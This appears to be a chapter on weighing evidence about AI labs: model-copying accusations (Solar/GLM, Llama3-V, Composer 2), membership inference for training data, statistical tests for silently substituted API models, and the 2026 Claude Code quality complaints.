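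On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another start-up, Sionic AI, claimed that Solar was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the main evidence was a 96.8% similarity between certain "LayerNorm" parameters in the two models. Sionic AI later gave the original figure as 0.99.

LayerNorm (layer normalisation) keeps the numbers inside a model from growing or shrinking out of control as they pass from layer to layer. It rescales them to a standard size, then multiplies each one by its own adjustable weight. In Solar and GLM, each set of these weights contains 4,096 numbers. The weights normally start at 1 and change during training, but they mostly stay positive and fairly close together.

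Ko compared the lists by cosine similarity. For two lists a and b, this is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the lists are proportional to each other, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

The trouble is that any two lists of similar positive numbers score close to 1. Take a = (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and b = (1.1, 1.0, 0.9). Their patterns are exact opposites, since one rises where the other falls, yet their cosine similarity is 2.98/3.02, or 0.99. More generally, if two long lists have unrelated patterns and each has a standard deviation equal to a fraction c of its average, then

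cos(a, b) ≈ 1 / (1 + c²)

A spread of 10% around the average gives a score of 0.99, and a spread of 23% still gives 0.95. The score is high mainly because both lists have a positive average.

Mean-centring corrects for this by subtracting each list's average from its entries before calculating the cosine. The result is the Pearson correlation. In the small example, the centred lists are (−0.1, 0, 0.1) and (0.1, 0, −0.1), and their correlation is −1.

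#### Upstage's response

Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, answered the accusation at a live-streamed briefing on 2 January. He presented training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. KoreaTechDesk describes curves in which the model's errors started high and fell gradually, while its scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, rose. A model trained from random weights should show this pattern, whereas a fine-tuned copy would perform well from the start.

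This was much better evidence than the LayerNorm figure. A company that had trained its model from scratch would almost certainly have such records, and one that had copied would have needed to forge them overnight. Suppose an honest company had a 95% chance of producing convincing records and a dishonest one had a 2% chance. The likelihood ratio for the accusation is then about 1/48, which would lower the probability of guilt from 50% to about 2%. But Upstage chose what to show, and nobody can authenticate a training log by watching a presentation. Checkpoints are harder to fake if an independent examiner can run them. The ministry planned a further round of verification.

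Kim was right that LayerNorm weights tend to be similar in unrelated models. They made up only about 0.0004% of Solar, and he argued that the remaining 99.9996% was therefore completely different from other models. This doesn't follow, because we can't infer anything about the rest of the weights from a similarity in the LayerNorm weights.

He also compared the models' tokenizers, the vocabularies of word fragments into which they split text. About 80,000 of the 196,000 entries in Solar's vocabulary, or 41%, also appeared in GLM's. He said that related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. The shared entries make up 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary of about 150,000. Either figure suggests that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but a company could replace the tokenizer and keep most of the other weights.

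Solar's general design was another clue, and a typical straw in the wind. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) says that Upstage chose settings close to those of GLM-4.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b because they had already proved successful. Both Solar and GLM-4.5-Air, for example, split parts of the network into 128 "experts" and send each word fragment to eight of them. Any team that reads its rivals' papers might make similar choices. Solar also differs from GLM-4.5 in some ways, such as using experts in every layer.

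Ko had meanwhile changed the accusation. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that the original analysis had disappeared from the web by the time of the briefing, and that a later post accused Upstage of using most of GLM's training code. This is a different accusation from copying weights and would need its own evidence. Kim replied that major developers of open models do not publish their training code, so Upstage could not have copied it.

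Ko then apologised. In a statement quoted in Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends*, he accepted that similar layer values alone were not enough to conclude that two models share weights.

#### The accuser's reanalysis

An apology made under public pressure is weak evidence about the model itself. Sionic AI's reanalysis, *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, is more useful because it added comparison models. These were INTELLECT-3, which its developers had openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which has no connection with either company.

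| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity at the most similar layer | Correlation after mean-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.99 | about 0.01 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Derived | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | about 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | about 0.02 |

We would expect a cosine similarity of 0.99 whether or not Upstage had copied, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. This was a hoop test so easy that every model in the comparison passed it.

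Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had copied GLM, Solar's tenth layer should have resembled GLM's tenth layer more than GLM's thirtieth. The average cosine similarity was almost the same for layers in the same position (0.95) as for layers in different positions (0.94).

The correlation of 1.0 for INTELLECT-3 could have been misleading if its developers had frozen the LayerNorm weights during fine-tuning. Sionic AI found that fine-tuning had changed about 96% of these weights in the earliest layers and about 0.1% in the deepest. The changes were too small to disrupt the pattern of the weights.

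After centring, the evidence favours Upstage, but only slightly if we go by counting alone. The correlation was near zero in both unrelated pairs but not in the one known derived pair. Adding the same imaginary cases as before puts the chance of a near-zero correlation at (0 + 1) / (1 + 2), or 33%, for derived pairs and (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%, for unrelated ones. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.44, which would reduce a 50% probability of copying only to 31%.

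The real ratio is probably much lower, because there is good reason to expect other derived pairs to behave like INTELLECT-3. Earlier research on HuRef, a fingerprinting method, found that fine-tuning barely changes the direction of a model's weights. However, someone hiding a copy could reset the LayerNorm weights, since there are few, and train the model until it recovered. Sionic AI concluded that these weights can't settle the question either way and recommended methods that examine more of the model.

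Outsiders can do this because Upstage has published Solar's weights, but they would need to choose the method carefully. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't match models with different numbers of layers, and Solar has 48 while GLM has 46. The tool also failed to find a parent for an earlier Upstage model, SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage had openly made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The case for Solar's independence therefore rests mainly on the training records, with some support from the centred correlation. The accusation was very probably false, and the evidence that prompted it gave it no support.

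### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

A confirmed case from 2024 had a much better clue. In late May, a small team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. Users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, by the Chinese company ModelBest and researchers at Tsinghua University. TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024) reports that the two models had very similar code, with some variables renamed, and the same tokenizer, including special symbols that ModelBest had newly defined.

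These similarities were suspicious, but they were mostly in code and settings that ModelBest had published. A team could have copied those and still trained its own weights. Both models also used Meta's Llama 3 as their language component, so some similarity between their weights would have had an innocent explanation.

The decisive clue was that Llama3-V shared an unusual ability with MiniCPM. Both could read the characters on the Tsinghua bamboo slips, Chinese texts more than 2,000 years old from the Warring States period, and both made the same mistakes. MiniCPM's developers had spent months scanning the slips and labelling the characters by hand, and TechNode reports that they had never released this data.

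Copying MiniCPM's weights would have given the Stanford team's model this ability, but the team had no obvious way to get the data to train its own model to do the same, so the sensitivity is high and the false-match rate is near zero. This is about as close to a doubly decisive test as an outsider is likely to find. Anyone could have checked the false-match rate by showing the same images to other models.

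Shared mistakes matter more than shared correct answers. Two models can agree on a correct answer because both have learned the truth, but there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two unrelated models each misread 10% of 1,000 characters, and when both misread the same character, they choose the same wrong answer one time in five. They would share about two mistakes, so dozens would be very hard to explain without a common origin. This estimate assumes the errors are independent. A badly worn character might mislead every model in the same way, so investigators should give less weight to errors on the hardest images.

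An account on BestHub describes more direct tests. MiniCPM's weights ran under Llama3-V's code once someone had renamed the variables, which shows only that the two designs were compatible. Adding a little random noise to those weights also produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V, which is harder to explain innocently.

The two students apologised within days. According to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*, they admitted that "our architecture is very similar" to MiniCPM's. They admitted less than they were accused of, because an architecture is only a model's design and does not include its weights. Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code* adds that the team hid its model from public view after the questions began. The bamboo slips remain the best evidence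 that the team also took the weights.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In another confirmed case, the clue was a name. Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. A user asked in a Cursor forum thread, *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, whether it was a fine-tuned version of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. People had reportedly found Kimi's name in technical details of the service. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor confirmed the connection after users pressed for an explanation.

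Finding the model's name was a smoking gun. Companies that build on someone else's model usually remove its name, so the probability of finding it is low even if the suspicion is correct, perhaps 5%. If the suspicion is wrong, the name could still be left over from an experiment, or someone could have faked the screenshot, but the probability of finding it is much lower, perhaps 0.1%. The likelihood ratio is then 50. If nobody had found the name, the ratio would have been 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95, which is almost no evidence in Cursor's favor.

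Cursor's confirmation established where the model came from, but not whether the company had done anything wrong. The forum user pointed out that Kimi's licence requires large commercial products to display its name prominently, which suggested that Cursor had breached the licence. Moonshot, the company with the most reason to complain, said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI. A Cursor executive also said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest went into Cursor's own training. The users were right that Composer 2 derived from Kimi and that Cursor had not disclosed this at launch, but the suggestion that Cursor had used Kimi without permission appears to have been wrong. Cursor kept the same base for its next version, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

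### Whether a model trained on a particular text

Authors and publishers often want to know whether a lab trained a model on their work. The published weights that help in copying cases don't settle this, because nobody can read a list of training documents out of them. Researchers use membership inference to try to tell from the model's behaviour whether a text was in the training data, which would make it a "member".

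The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or word fragment. For a text of n tokens, the average loss is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token i | all earlier tokens)

A low loss means that the model predicted the text well. Training reduces the loss on the training texts, so a very low loss suggests that the text was one of them. But a model also predicts clichés, legal boilerplate and much-quoted passages well, even when it was not trained on that particular document. Better versions of the test therefore compare the loss with another model's loss on the same text, or focus on the words the model predicted least well.

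Companies often hide these probabilities from customers, so outsiders need a method that works with ordinary answers. *DE-COP* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes one. The researchers show the model an exact passage from a book and three paraphrases, and ask which is the original. They vary the order of the options because models tend to favour certain positions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so a model that does much better may have seen the passage before.

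#### The O'Reilly books

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) used this method in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* to test OpenAI's models on 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical books that co-author Tim O'Reilly founded. He had an interest in the result, though his company also gave the researchers legal access to text that is normally behind a paywall.

The study compared material published before each model's training cutoff, which could have been in the training data, with material published afterwards, which could not. Results are given as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen older item scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. An AUROC of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the groups. On paywalled text, GPT-4o scored 0.82, much higher than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was relatively better at recognising the publisher's free samples.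 GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, scored about 0.5.

We can get a rough likelihood ratio from an AUROC of 0.82, though the AUROC doesn't mean there is an 82% chance that OpenAI trained on the books. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the newer books would flag about half of the older ones. The likelihood ratio for a flagged book would then be about 5. That is useful but modest evidence, and it depends on the newer books being representative of books that OpenAI didn't train on.

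The two groups of books differ in age as well as in whether OpenAI could have trained on them. A model will know more about a programming language that was popular before its training cutoff than about one released later, and this could help it recognise an author's wording without having seen the book. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that this problem can be serious. They built simple classifiers that used only clues in the texts, such as dates and vocabulary, without consulting a language model. On commonly used test sets, these classifiers separated texts in the training data from texts outside it better than the leading membership inference methods did.

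Rosenblat and colleagues tried to address this objection by also testing GPT-4o mini, which has the same cutoff as GPT-4o. If the older passages were simply easier to pick out, the smaller model should have found them easier too, and it didn't. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, but perhaps only a larger model knows enough about older technology, from manuals, blogs and forums, to benefit from the difference in age. A larger model may also memorise more, so either explanation could account for the gap between the two models.

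Membership inference has also done badly where researchers could check the answers. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested it on the Pythia models, whose training data is public, so they could compare members with non-members drawn from the same sources. In most settings the methods barely beat random guessing. The researchers attributed this to a large model seeing most texts only once or so among an enormous number of others, and to many non-members overlapping heavily with texts it did see. The result doesn't refute the O'Reilly study, because the tests did not include DE-COP and a famous or widely copied book would leave a stronger trace than a typical web page. But a high score isn't proof until other explanations have been ruled out.

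Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic criticism in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. To find the false-match rate for an accusation against GPT-4o, we would need to know how GPT-4o would have scored if OpenAI had trained it in the same way but without the books. No such model exists, and outsiders can't afford to build one. An accuser has to use other books or other models as substitutes and argue that they are good ones.

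Even if OpenAI trained GPT-4o on the books, it may not have deliberately bypassed the paywall. Users may have pasted passages into ChatGPT, or a web crawl may have collected a pirated copy.

#### Planting a marker in advance

Zhang and colleagues describe how publishers can get a known false-match rate if they prepare before the lab collects its data. The publisher generates, say, 1,000 random strings of text, picks one at random to include in the book, and keeps the other 999 secret. Later it measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the model never trained on the book, each string is equally likely to have the lowest loss, so the published one has exactly a 1 in 1,000 chance. The book's age doesn't affect the result, because all the strings are the same age.

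Suppose a model trained on the book would rank the published string first 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.3/0.001, or 300. This is a smoking gun test, so failing it is only weak evidence against training, because a model can easily train on a string once without memorizing it. Repeating the string throughout the book would make memorization more likely, but it would also make the string easier for the lab to notice and remove. The publisher also needs a way to compare the model's losses, which many commercial services don't provide.

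The Tsinghua bamboo slips worked a little like this by accident, because ModelBest had data that nobody else could have used. A publisher could put different random strings in its free samples and its paywalled chapters to learn which of them the model had trained on, although the paywalled text could still have come from a pirated copy.

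## Inferring a hidden change in a model from its outputs

Customers often suspect that a provider has changed the model they use. Providers have a reason to do this quietly, because a smaller model costs less to run, as does a quantized one, whose weights are rounded to save memory. But a chatbot or coding tool also depends on its settings (such as how long the model reasons before answering), its system prompt (standing instructions the company adds to every conversation), and ordinary software that selects the model's input. Changing any of these can make the product much worse even if the model stays the same.

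A model can also seem worse when it hasn't changed. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that worked on Monday may fail on Tuesday. Users move on to harder tasks or longer prompts. An interface that stops displaying the model's reasoning can make it seem that the model has stopped reasoning. Expectations also rise, and people who were once amazed that a tool worked start to notice its mistakes. Complaints prompt more complaints, because someone who has read that a model is getting worse will blame it for the next bad answer.

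In an April 2026 Hacker News discussion titled *Issue: Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with Feb updates*, one programmer compared a week of messages to Anthropic's Claude with those from the previous three weeks. Messages containing expletives had become 2.2 times as common. The programmer concluded that either the model or their own patience had degraded, and we can't tell which from this clue.

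### How to test for a change

Someone who suspects a change can test for it in five steps.

1. Fix the prompts. Use the same wording, settings and scoring every time, and choose prompts like the ones people are complaining about.
2. Send each prompt many times, because a single answer reveals little about how often the model would give it.
3. Save a dated baseline. For a model with published weights, a tester can run the original at any time. For a closed model the only baseline is a set of answers that someone saved before the suspected change.
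4. Add a control endpoint. An endpoint is an address at which a provider serves a model, and the control should be one that has probably not changed. If its answers shift as well, the likely cause is the tester's own software.
5. Compare the old and new answers with a two-sample test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

A permutation test is a simple way to do the last step. The tester shuffles the old and new answers together, deals them into two piles of the original sizes, and measures the difference between the piles. Suppose three of 1,000 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one. The p-value is then about 0.003, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing changed. Reading it as the probability that nothing changed would be the prosecutor's fallacy again.

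Comparing a model's outputs before and after a suspected change reveals little if the samples are small. Suppose the model's success rate on coding tasks falls from 60% to 50%. With 50 attempts before and 50 after, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so chance would often produce a drop that large. With 1,000 attempts on each side, the standard error is about 2 points, and chance would almost never produce such a drop.

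### Two claims about GPT-4

A well-designed comparison can still measure the wrong thing. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse, as users had been saying for months.

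The June version had started wrapping its programs in formatting marks that make code easier to read on a web page. The researchers submitted each answer exactly as the model wrote it, so the marks made working programs fail. When they later removed the extra text, the June version solved 70% of the problems and the March version solved 52%.

The paper also reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so neither had shown any skill at telling primes from other numbers.

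GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and this could break a customer's software. But the study did not show a general decline. It was also not evidence of a secret change, because the versions it compared were openly different, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*.

That December, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. OpenAI replied that it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some people suggested a "winter break" explanation, that GPT-4 had learned from its training data that people do less work in December. Rob Lynch, a developer, tested this by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task with either a May or a December date in the system prompt. Across 477 answers for each date, the average length was 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, with a p-value of about 0.0000002. Ian Arawjo, a researcher, then tried to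 reproduce the result with 80 answers for each date and found no significant difference.

The failed replication is weak evidence against the effect Lynch reported. With 80 answers per date, an effect that large would reach the usual 5% significance threshold only about 56% of the time. A null result therefore had a 44% chance if the effect was real and a 95% chance if it wasn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.46. But Lynch had used a single task, and answers that are 5% shorter barely count as laziness. Even if confirmed, the effect would have supported OpenAI only slightly, by explaining how an unchanged model could behave differently in December.

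### Testing for a substituted model

Many companies sell access to open models such as Meta's Llama, and the published weights give testers an ideal baseline. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used this to check whether such companies were serving the model they advertised. They collected answers from the original weights (P) and from the company's endpoint (Q), then calculated a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

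distance = average similarity within P + average similarity within Q − 2 × average similarity between P and Q

The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character or word fragment. Suppose, for simplicity, that answers are single words that score 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The original model answers "red" half the time and "blue" half the time, while the endpoint answers "red" 90% of the time and "blue" 10% of the time. The average similarity is 0.5 between two answers from the original model, 0.82 between two from the endpoint, and 0.5 between one from each, so the distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.32. If the endpoint served the original model, the distance would be zero apart from random error.

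Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked a model to continue a Wikipedia passage, and collected about ten answers to each. In simulations where they quantized a model or added a hidden watermark to its text, the test had a median sensitivity of 77%. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, and 11 failed. The false-alarm rate was about 1%, so 31 endpoints serving unaltered models should have produced fewer than one failure on average.

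Most of those 11 endpoints must therefore have differed from the published model, but the test doesn't show how. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers were also less varied than the original's. A different model could cause this, and so could a lower temperature setting, which makes word choice less random. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test, although the researchers didn't share anything with any of the companies before publication.

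*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines providers that try to avoid detection. A provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model is especially hard to catch. When a quantized copy supplied 20% of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate, so a failed test had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

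Other checks did no better. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's writing from the original's were right about half the time, as random guessing would be. Asking the model about itself usually revealed its family name but not its size or whether it was quantized. On the MMLU test, one large Llama model scored 78.2% and its quantized version 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send those to the real model.

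Honest providers can also fail such tests. Cai and colleagues turned off random word choice and sent 100 requests to several companies' endpoints, and the answers never exactly matched those from their own copy of the model. Different chips and software produce small numerical differences that can change a word, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test reliably catches a provider determined to cheat. Secure hardware that certifies which model is running would be more reliable, but the provider would have to install it.

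### Newer tests and honest variation

Later researchers have tried to allow for the many legitimate ways to run a model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, starts from the observation that a changed temperature or system prompt tends to shift all of an endpoint's answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that the real model would be very unlikely to write. The tester runs a copy of the advertised model and gives each answer a score:

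score = (how improbable the answer was − how improbable a typical answer would be) / standard deviation

The improbability is the same loss that membership inference uses, summed over the answer instead of averaged. The tester then finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero, which removes any shift affecting the whole batch. Next, the tester counts the answers that still score above 3. An endpoint fails if the count is higher than the tester would expect from the real model under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

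The test was tried on 26 apparently honest endpoints and on simulated cheats that sent 10% of requests to another model. These results are for 200 requests and one main substitute for each advertised model. The last column is a cautious estimate because it divides the detection rate by the highest false-alarm rate.

| Advertised model and type of request | Cheats detected | Highest false-alarm rate at an honest endpoint | Likelihood ratio of a failed test |
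|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short answers | 33% | 3.5% | 9 |
| Qwen, ordinary requests | 69% | 0.2% | 345 |
| Gemma, short answers | 89% | 0.3% | about 300 |
| Gemma, ordinary requests | 100% | 6.9% | 14 |

The same test can therefore provide modest or very strong evidence, depending on the model and how people use it. But in ordinary requests, it almost never caught an older release of Qwen substituted for the newer one when the answers came from the developer's own platform instead of another provider's. Gao and colleagues' method did worse, catching none of the 10% substitutions in the short-answer tests once its threshold allowed for the same range of honest configurations.

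Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask an endpoint for random numbers or strings, because each model's supposedly random outputs follow characteristic patterns. Their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers selling the same model. They attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software, so a flag may mean only that two providers run the same model differently.

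The prior odds also vary between sellers. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of unofficial resellers in which about 46% of endpoints failed an identity check. One of these was sold as GPT-5 but resembled GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. That figure of 46% would be a poor prior for a lab serving its own model through its own website, because that is a different kind of business.

Closed models have no public weights to compare with, so testers have to watch for changes over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first words of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. This is a useful base rate, though nobody knows how many of the 37 were real, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. The researchers also asked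 four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Many providers hide these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get around this by finding prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to begin its answer with either of two words. At the lowest temperature, even a tiny change to the model can make one of those words disappear from its answers. They monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog about redirecting requests for an old Mistral model to a newer one, so the test had correctly detected a substitution that the company had disclosed.

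### The Claude Code complaints

All these tests examine a model, but people use the model through a product. The difference mattered in the spring of 2026, when many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had become careless and forgetful. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported widespread speculation that Anthropic was short of computing power and had weakened Claude to use less of it.

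The most detailed evidence was an analysis posted on GitHub in early April, which Nolan attributes to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, it covered 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file) and 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning. Claw Times, citing The Register, reports that the average number of times Claude read code before each edit fell from 6.6 to two. A script that looked for phrases associated with giving up early or avoiding responsibility flagged 173 cases in the 17 days after 8 March, and none before. Signs of frustration in users' prompts rose from 5.8% to 9.8%.

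This was much better evidence than an impression. The logs gave a dated baseline, which few other users had because Claude Code deleted old logs after 20 days by default. The threefold fall in reading before editing was also large and relevant to the complaint.

But the tasks were not fixed and there was no control. One commenter on Hacker News suggested that the team had used so many AI agents at once that its code had become unmaintainable, which would make any model perform worse. The phrase count is also hard to interpret. If the team chose the phrases after noticing bad behaviour, the phrases would be more common in the bad period, and the earlier count of zero means little unless the team also ran the script on older logs. Claude wrote the report, so a reader would want to check the calculations.

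#### Anthropic's first response

The analysis had linked the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on 6 April that the update affected only the interface. Saved logs no longer contained the reasoning, so anyone studying them could think Claude had not reasoned when its reasoning was only hidden. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* describes the same problem. The logs contained an encrypted signature with no readable text. The text that Anthropic does provide is a summary, so an outsider who measures its length is not measuring the length of the reasoning itself.

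Cherny acknowledged two other changes. Since 9 February, Claude had decided for itself how long to reason, and since early March the default effort had been medium instead of high. Cherny said a pop-up had told users about the lower default and that they could raise it. An Anthropic spokesperson also denied that the company degraded its models to cope with demand. Nolan later wrote in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026) that the company had at first implied nothing was wrong and users were largely to blame.

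#### The postmortem

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product.

| Change | Dates | Intended purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits and lower token use | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| Old reasoning cleared from sessions left idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug cleared it on every later turn, making Claude forgetful and repetitive |
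| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy answers | A 3% drop in one evaluation |

Anthropic said that it never intentionally degrades its models and that its API, which developers use to connect their own software to Claude, was unaffected. Commenting on the postmortem in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the independent developer Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were well founded but the models were not to blame. Willison had 11 open sessions that had been idle for at least an hour, so the bug would have affected an ordinary way of working.

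The company's own checks had missed all this. Some staff used a different build of the product, the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and the initial evaluations showed no harm from the word limits. An outside test of the underlying model would have missed it too. Gao and colleagues' method, applied to Claude's API before and after 4 March, should have found no change, and a journalist could easily have reported this as proof that users were imagining the problems.

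One Hacker News commenter also cited an independent tracker as showing no issue. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* describes it as a daily run of the latest Claude Code release on a fixed set of programming tasks. This at least tested the product, but with about 50 tasks a day, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. Detecting a three-point drop 80% of the time would take roughly 4,400 independent runs before the change and as many after it, or about three months of daily tests on each side, and the word limits lasted four days. Short automated tasks would also be unlikely to include a session that someone had left idle for an hour.

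#### What the evidence established

The users were right that Claude Code had got worse. The logs made this probable before Anthropic admitted it, and the postmortem confirmed it, though it did not confirm every measurement. The analysis estimated that reasoning had fallen by about 67% by late February, before any of the three changes. Cherny's explanation for that period was the February switch to letting Claude decide how long to reason, which the postmortem does not list as a fault. The word limits came too late to explain anything in the analysis, and the bug could have affected only roughly the last few days it covered.

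A commenter who claimed to have written the report went much further, alleging that Anthropic was varying the amount of reasoning with server load, had cut it to about a tenth for subscribers, and had hidden the reasoning so that nobody would notice. The logs gave little reason to prefer this account to the one in the postmortem. Claude would read less code and make more mistakes whether the cause was secret rationing, a lower default or a bug, so those clues have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for intent, however strong they are as evidence of a decline.

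Users who tried to restore the old settings got mixed results. One reported on Hacker News that the earlier quality returned after they raised the effort setting and turned off Claude's control over its own reasoning time. The commenter who alleged rationing had done both and still saw the problem, and a research manager at Microsoft complained of sloppy work at maximum effort. The bug might explain some of these failures, since it did not depend on the effort setting.

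Anthropic's denial is also weak evidence, because a company that was secretly rationing reasoning would probably deny it too. The postmortem's details are stronger evidence, because they included dates and version numbers that let users check some of its claims against their own records. The postmortem also showed that whether a change was deliberate and whether it was secret are separate questions. Anthropic chose to lower the default effort, partly to reduce token use, but it told users through a pop-up that many seem to have missed or ignored. Users weren't told about the bug, but Anthropic apparently didn't know about it at the time either.

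Whether Anthropic secretly rationed computing power remains unresolved. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, and the company had tightened usage limits at peak hours. A shortage would make secret rationing more likely, but it would also give an honest company good reason to lower a default or clear old data. After the postmortem, according to InfoQ, Reddit users also complained that Claude Code passed some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, and that this was visible only in detailed logs.

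The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that apparent declines in a model often come from the surrounding software or infrastructure. In an earlier case in 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks, according to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues. These precedents raise the prior odds that a wave of complaints reflects a real fault, but lower the odds that the lab secretly weakened the model.

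If Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, quality should have fallen at peak hours and recovered at quiet ones. Neither a lower default nor the bug would cause that pattern. A tester could have checked for it by running the same tasks every hour through a Claude Code subscription, with the effort setting fixed and a new session each time, and through the API as a control. Logs of everyday work are a poor substitute because people do different work at different times of day.

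## What silence, missing documents and clean test results show

Some evidence about a lab is the absence of something. An auditor may test a model for days and find nothing wrong, or a safety report may leave out a result that readers expected. Clean tests and silence are both ordinary clues, and their worth depends on how often they turn up at guilty labs compared with innocent ones. People often mistake them for proof, taking a clean test to show innocence and silence to show guilt.

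### The value of a clean result

The earlier formula for a missing clue also covers a clean test, where the missing clue is an alarm:

**likelihood ratio of a clean result = (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)**

Suppose a test catches 10% of flawed models and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.98, or 0.92, so an auditor who thought a flaw was 50% likely should lower that estimate to 48%. An alarm has a ratio of 0.10/0.02, or 5, and should raise the same estimate to 83%. The test can therefore be worth running for its alarms, even though a clean result is only weak evidence that a model is sound.

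The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 2% and varies the sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Probability of a flaw afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 48% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1% |

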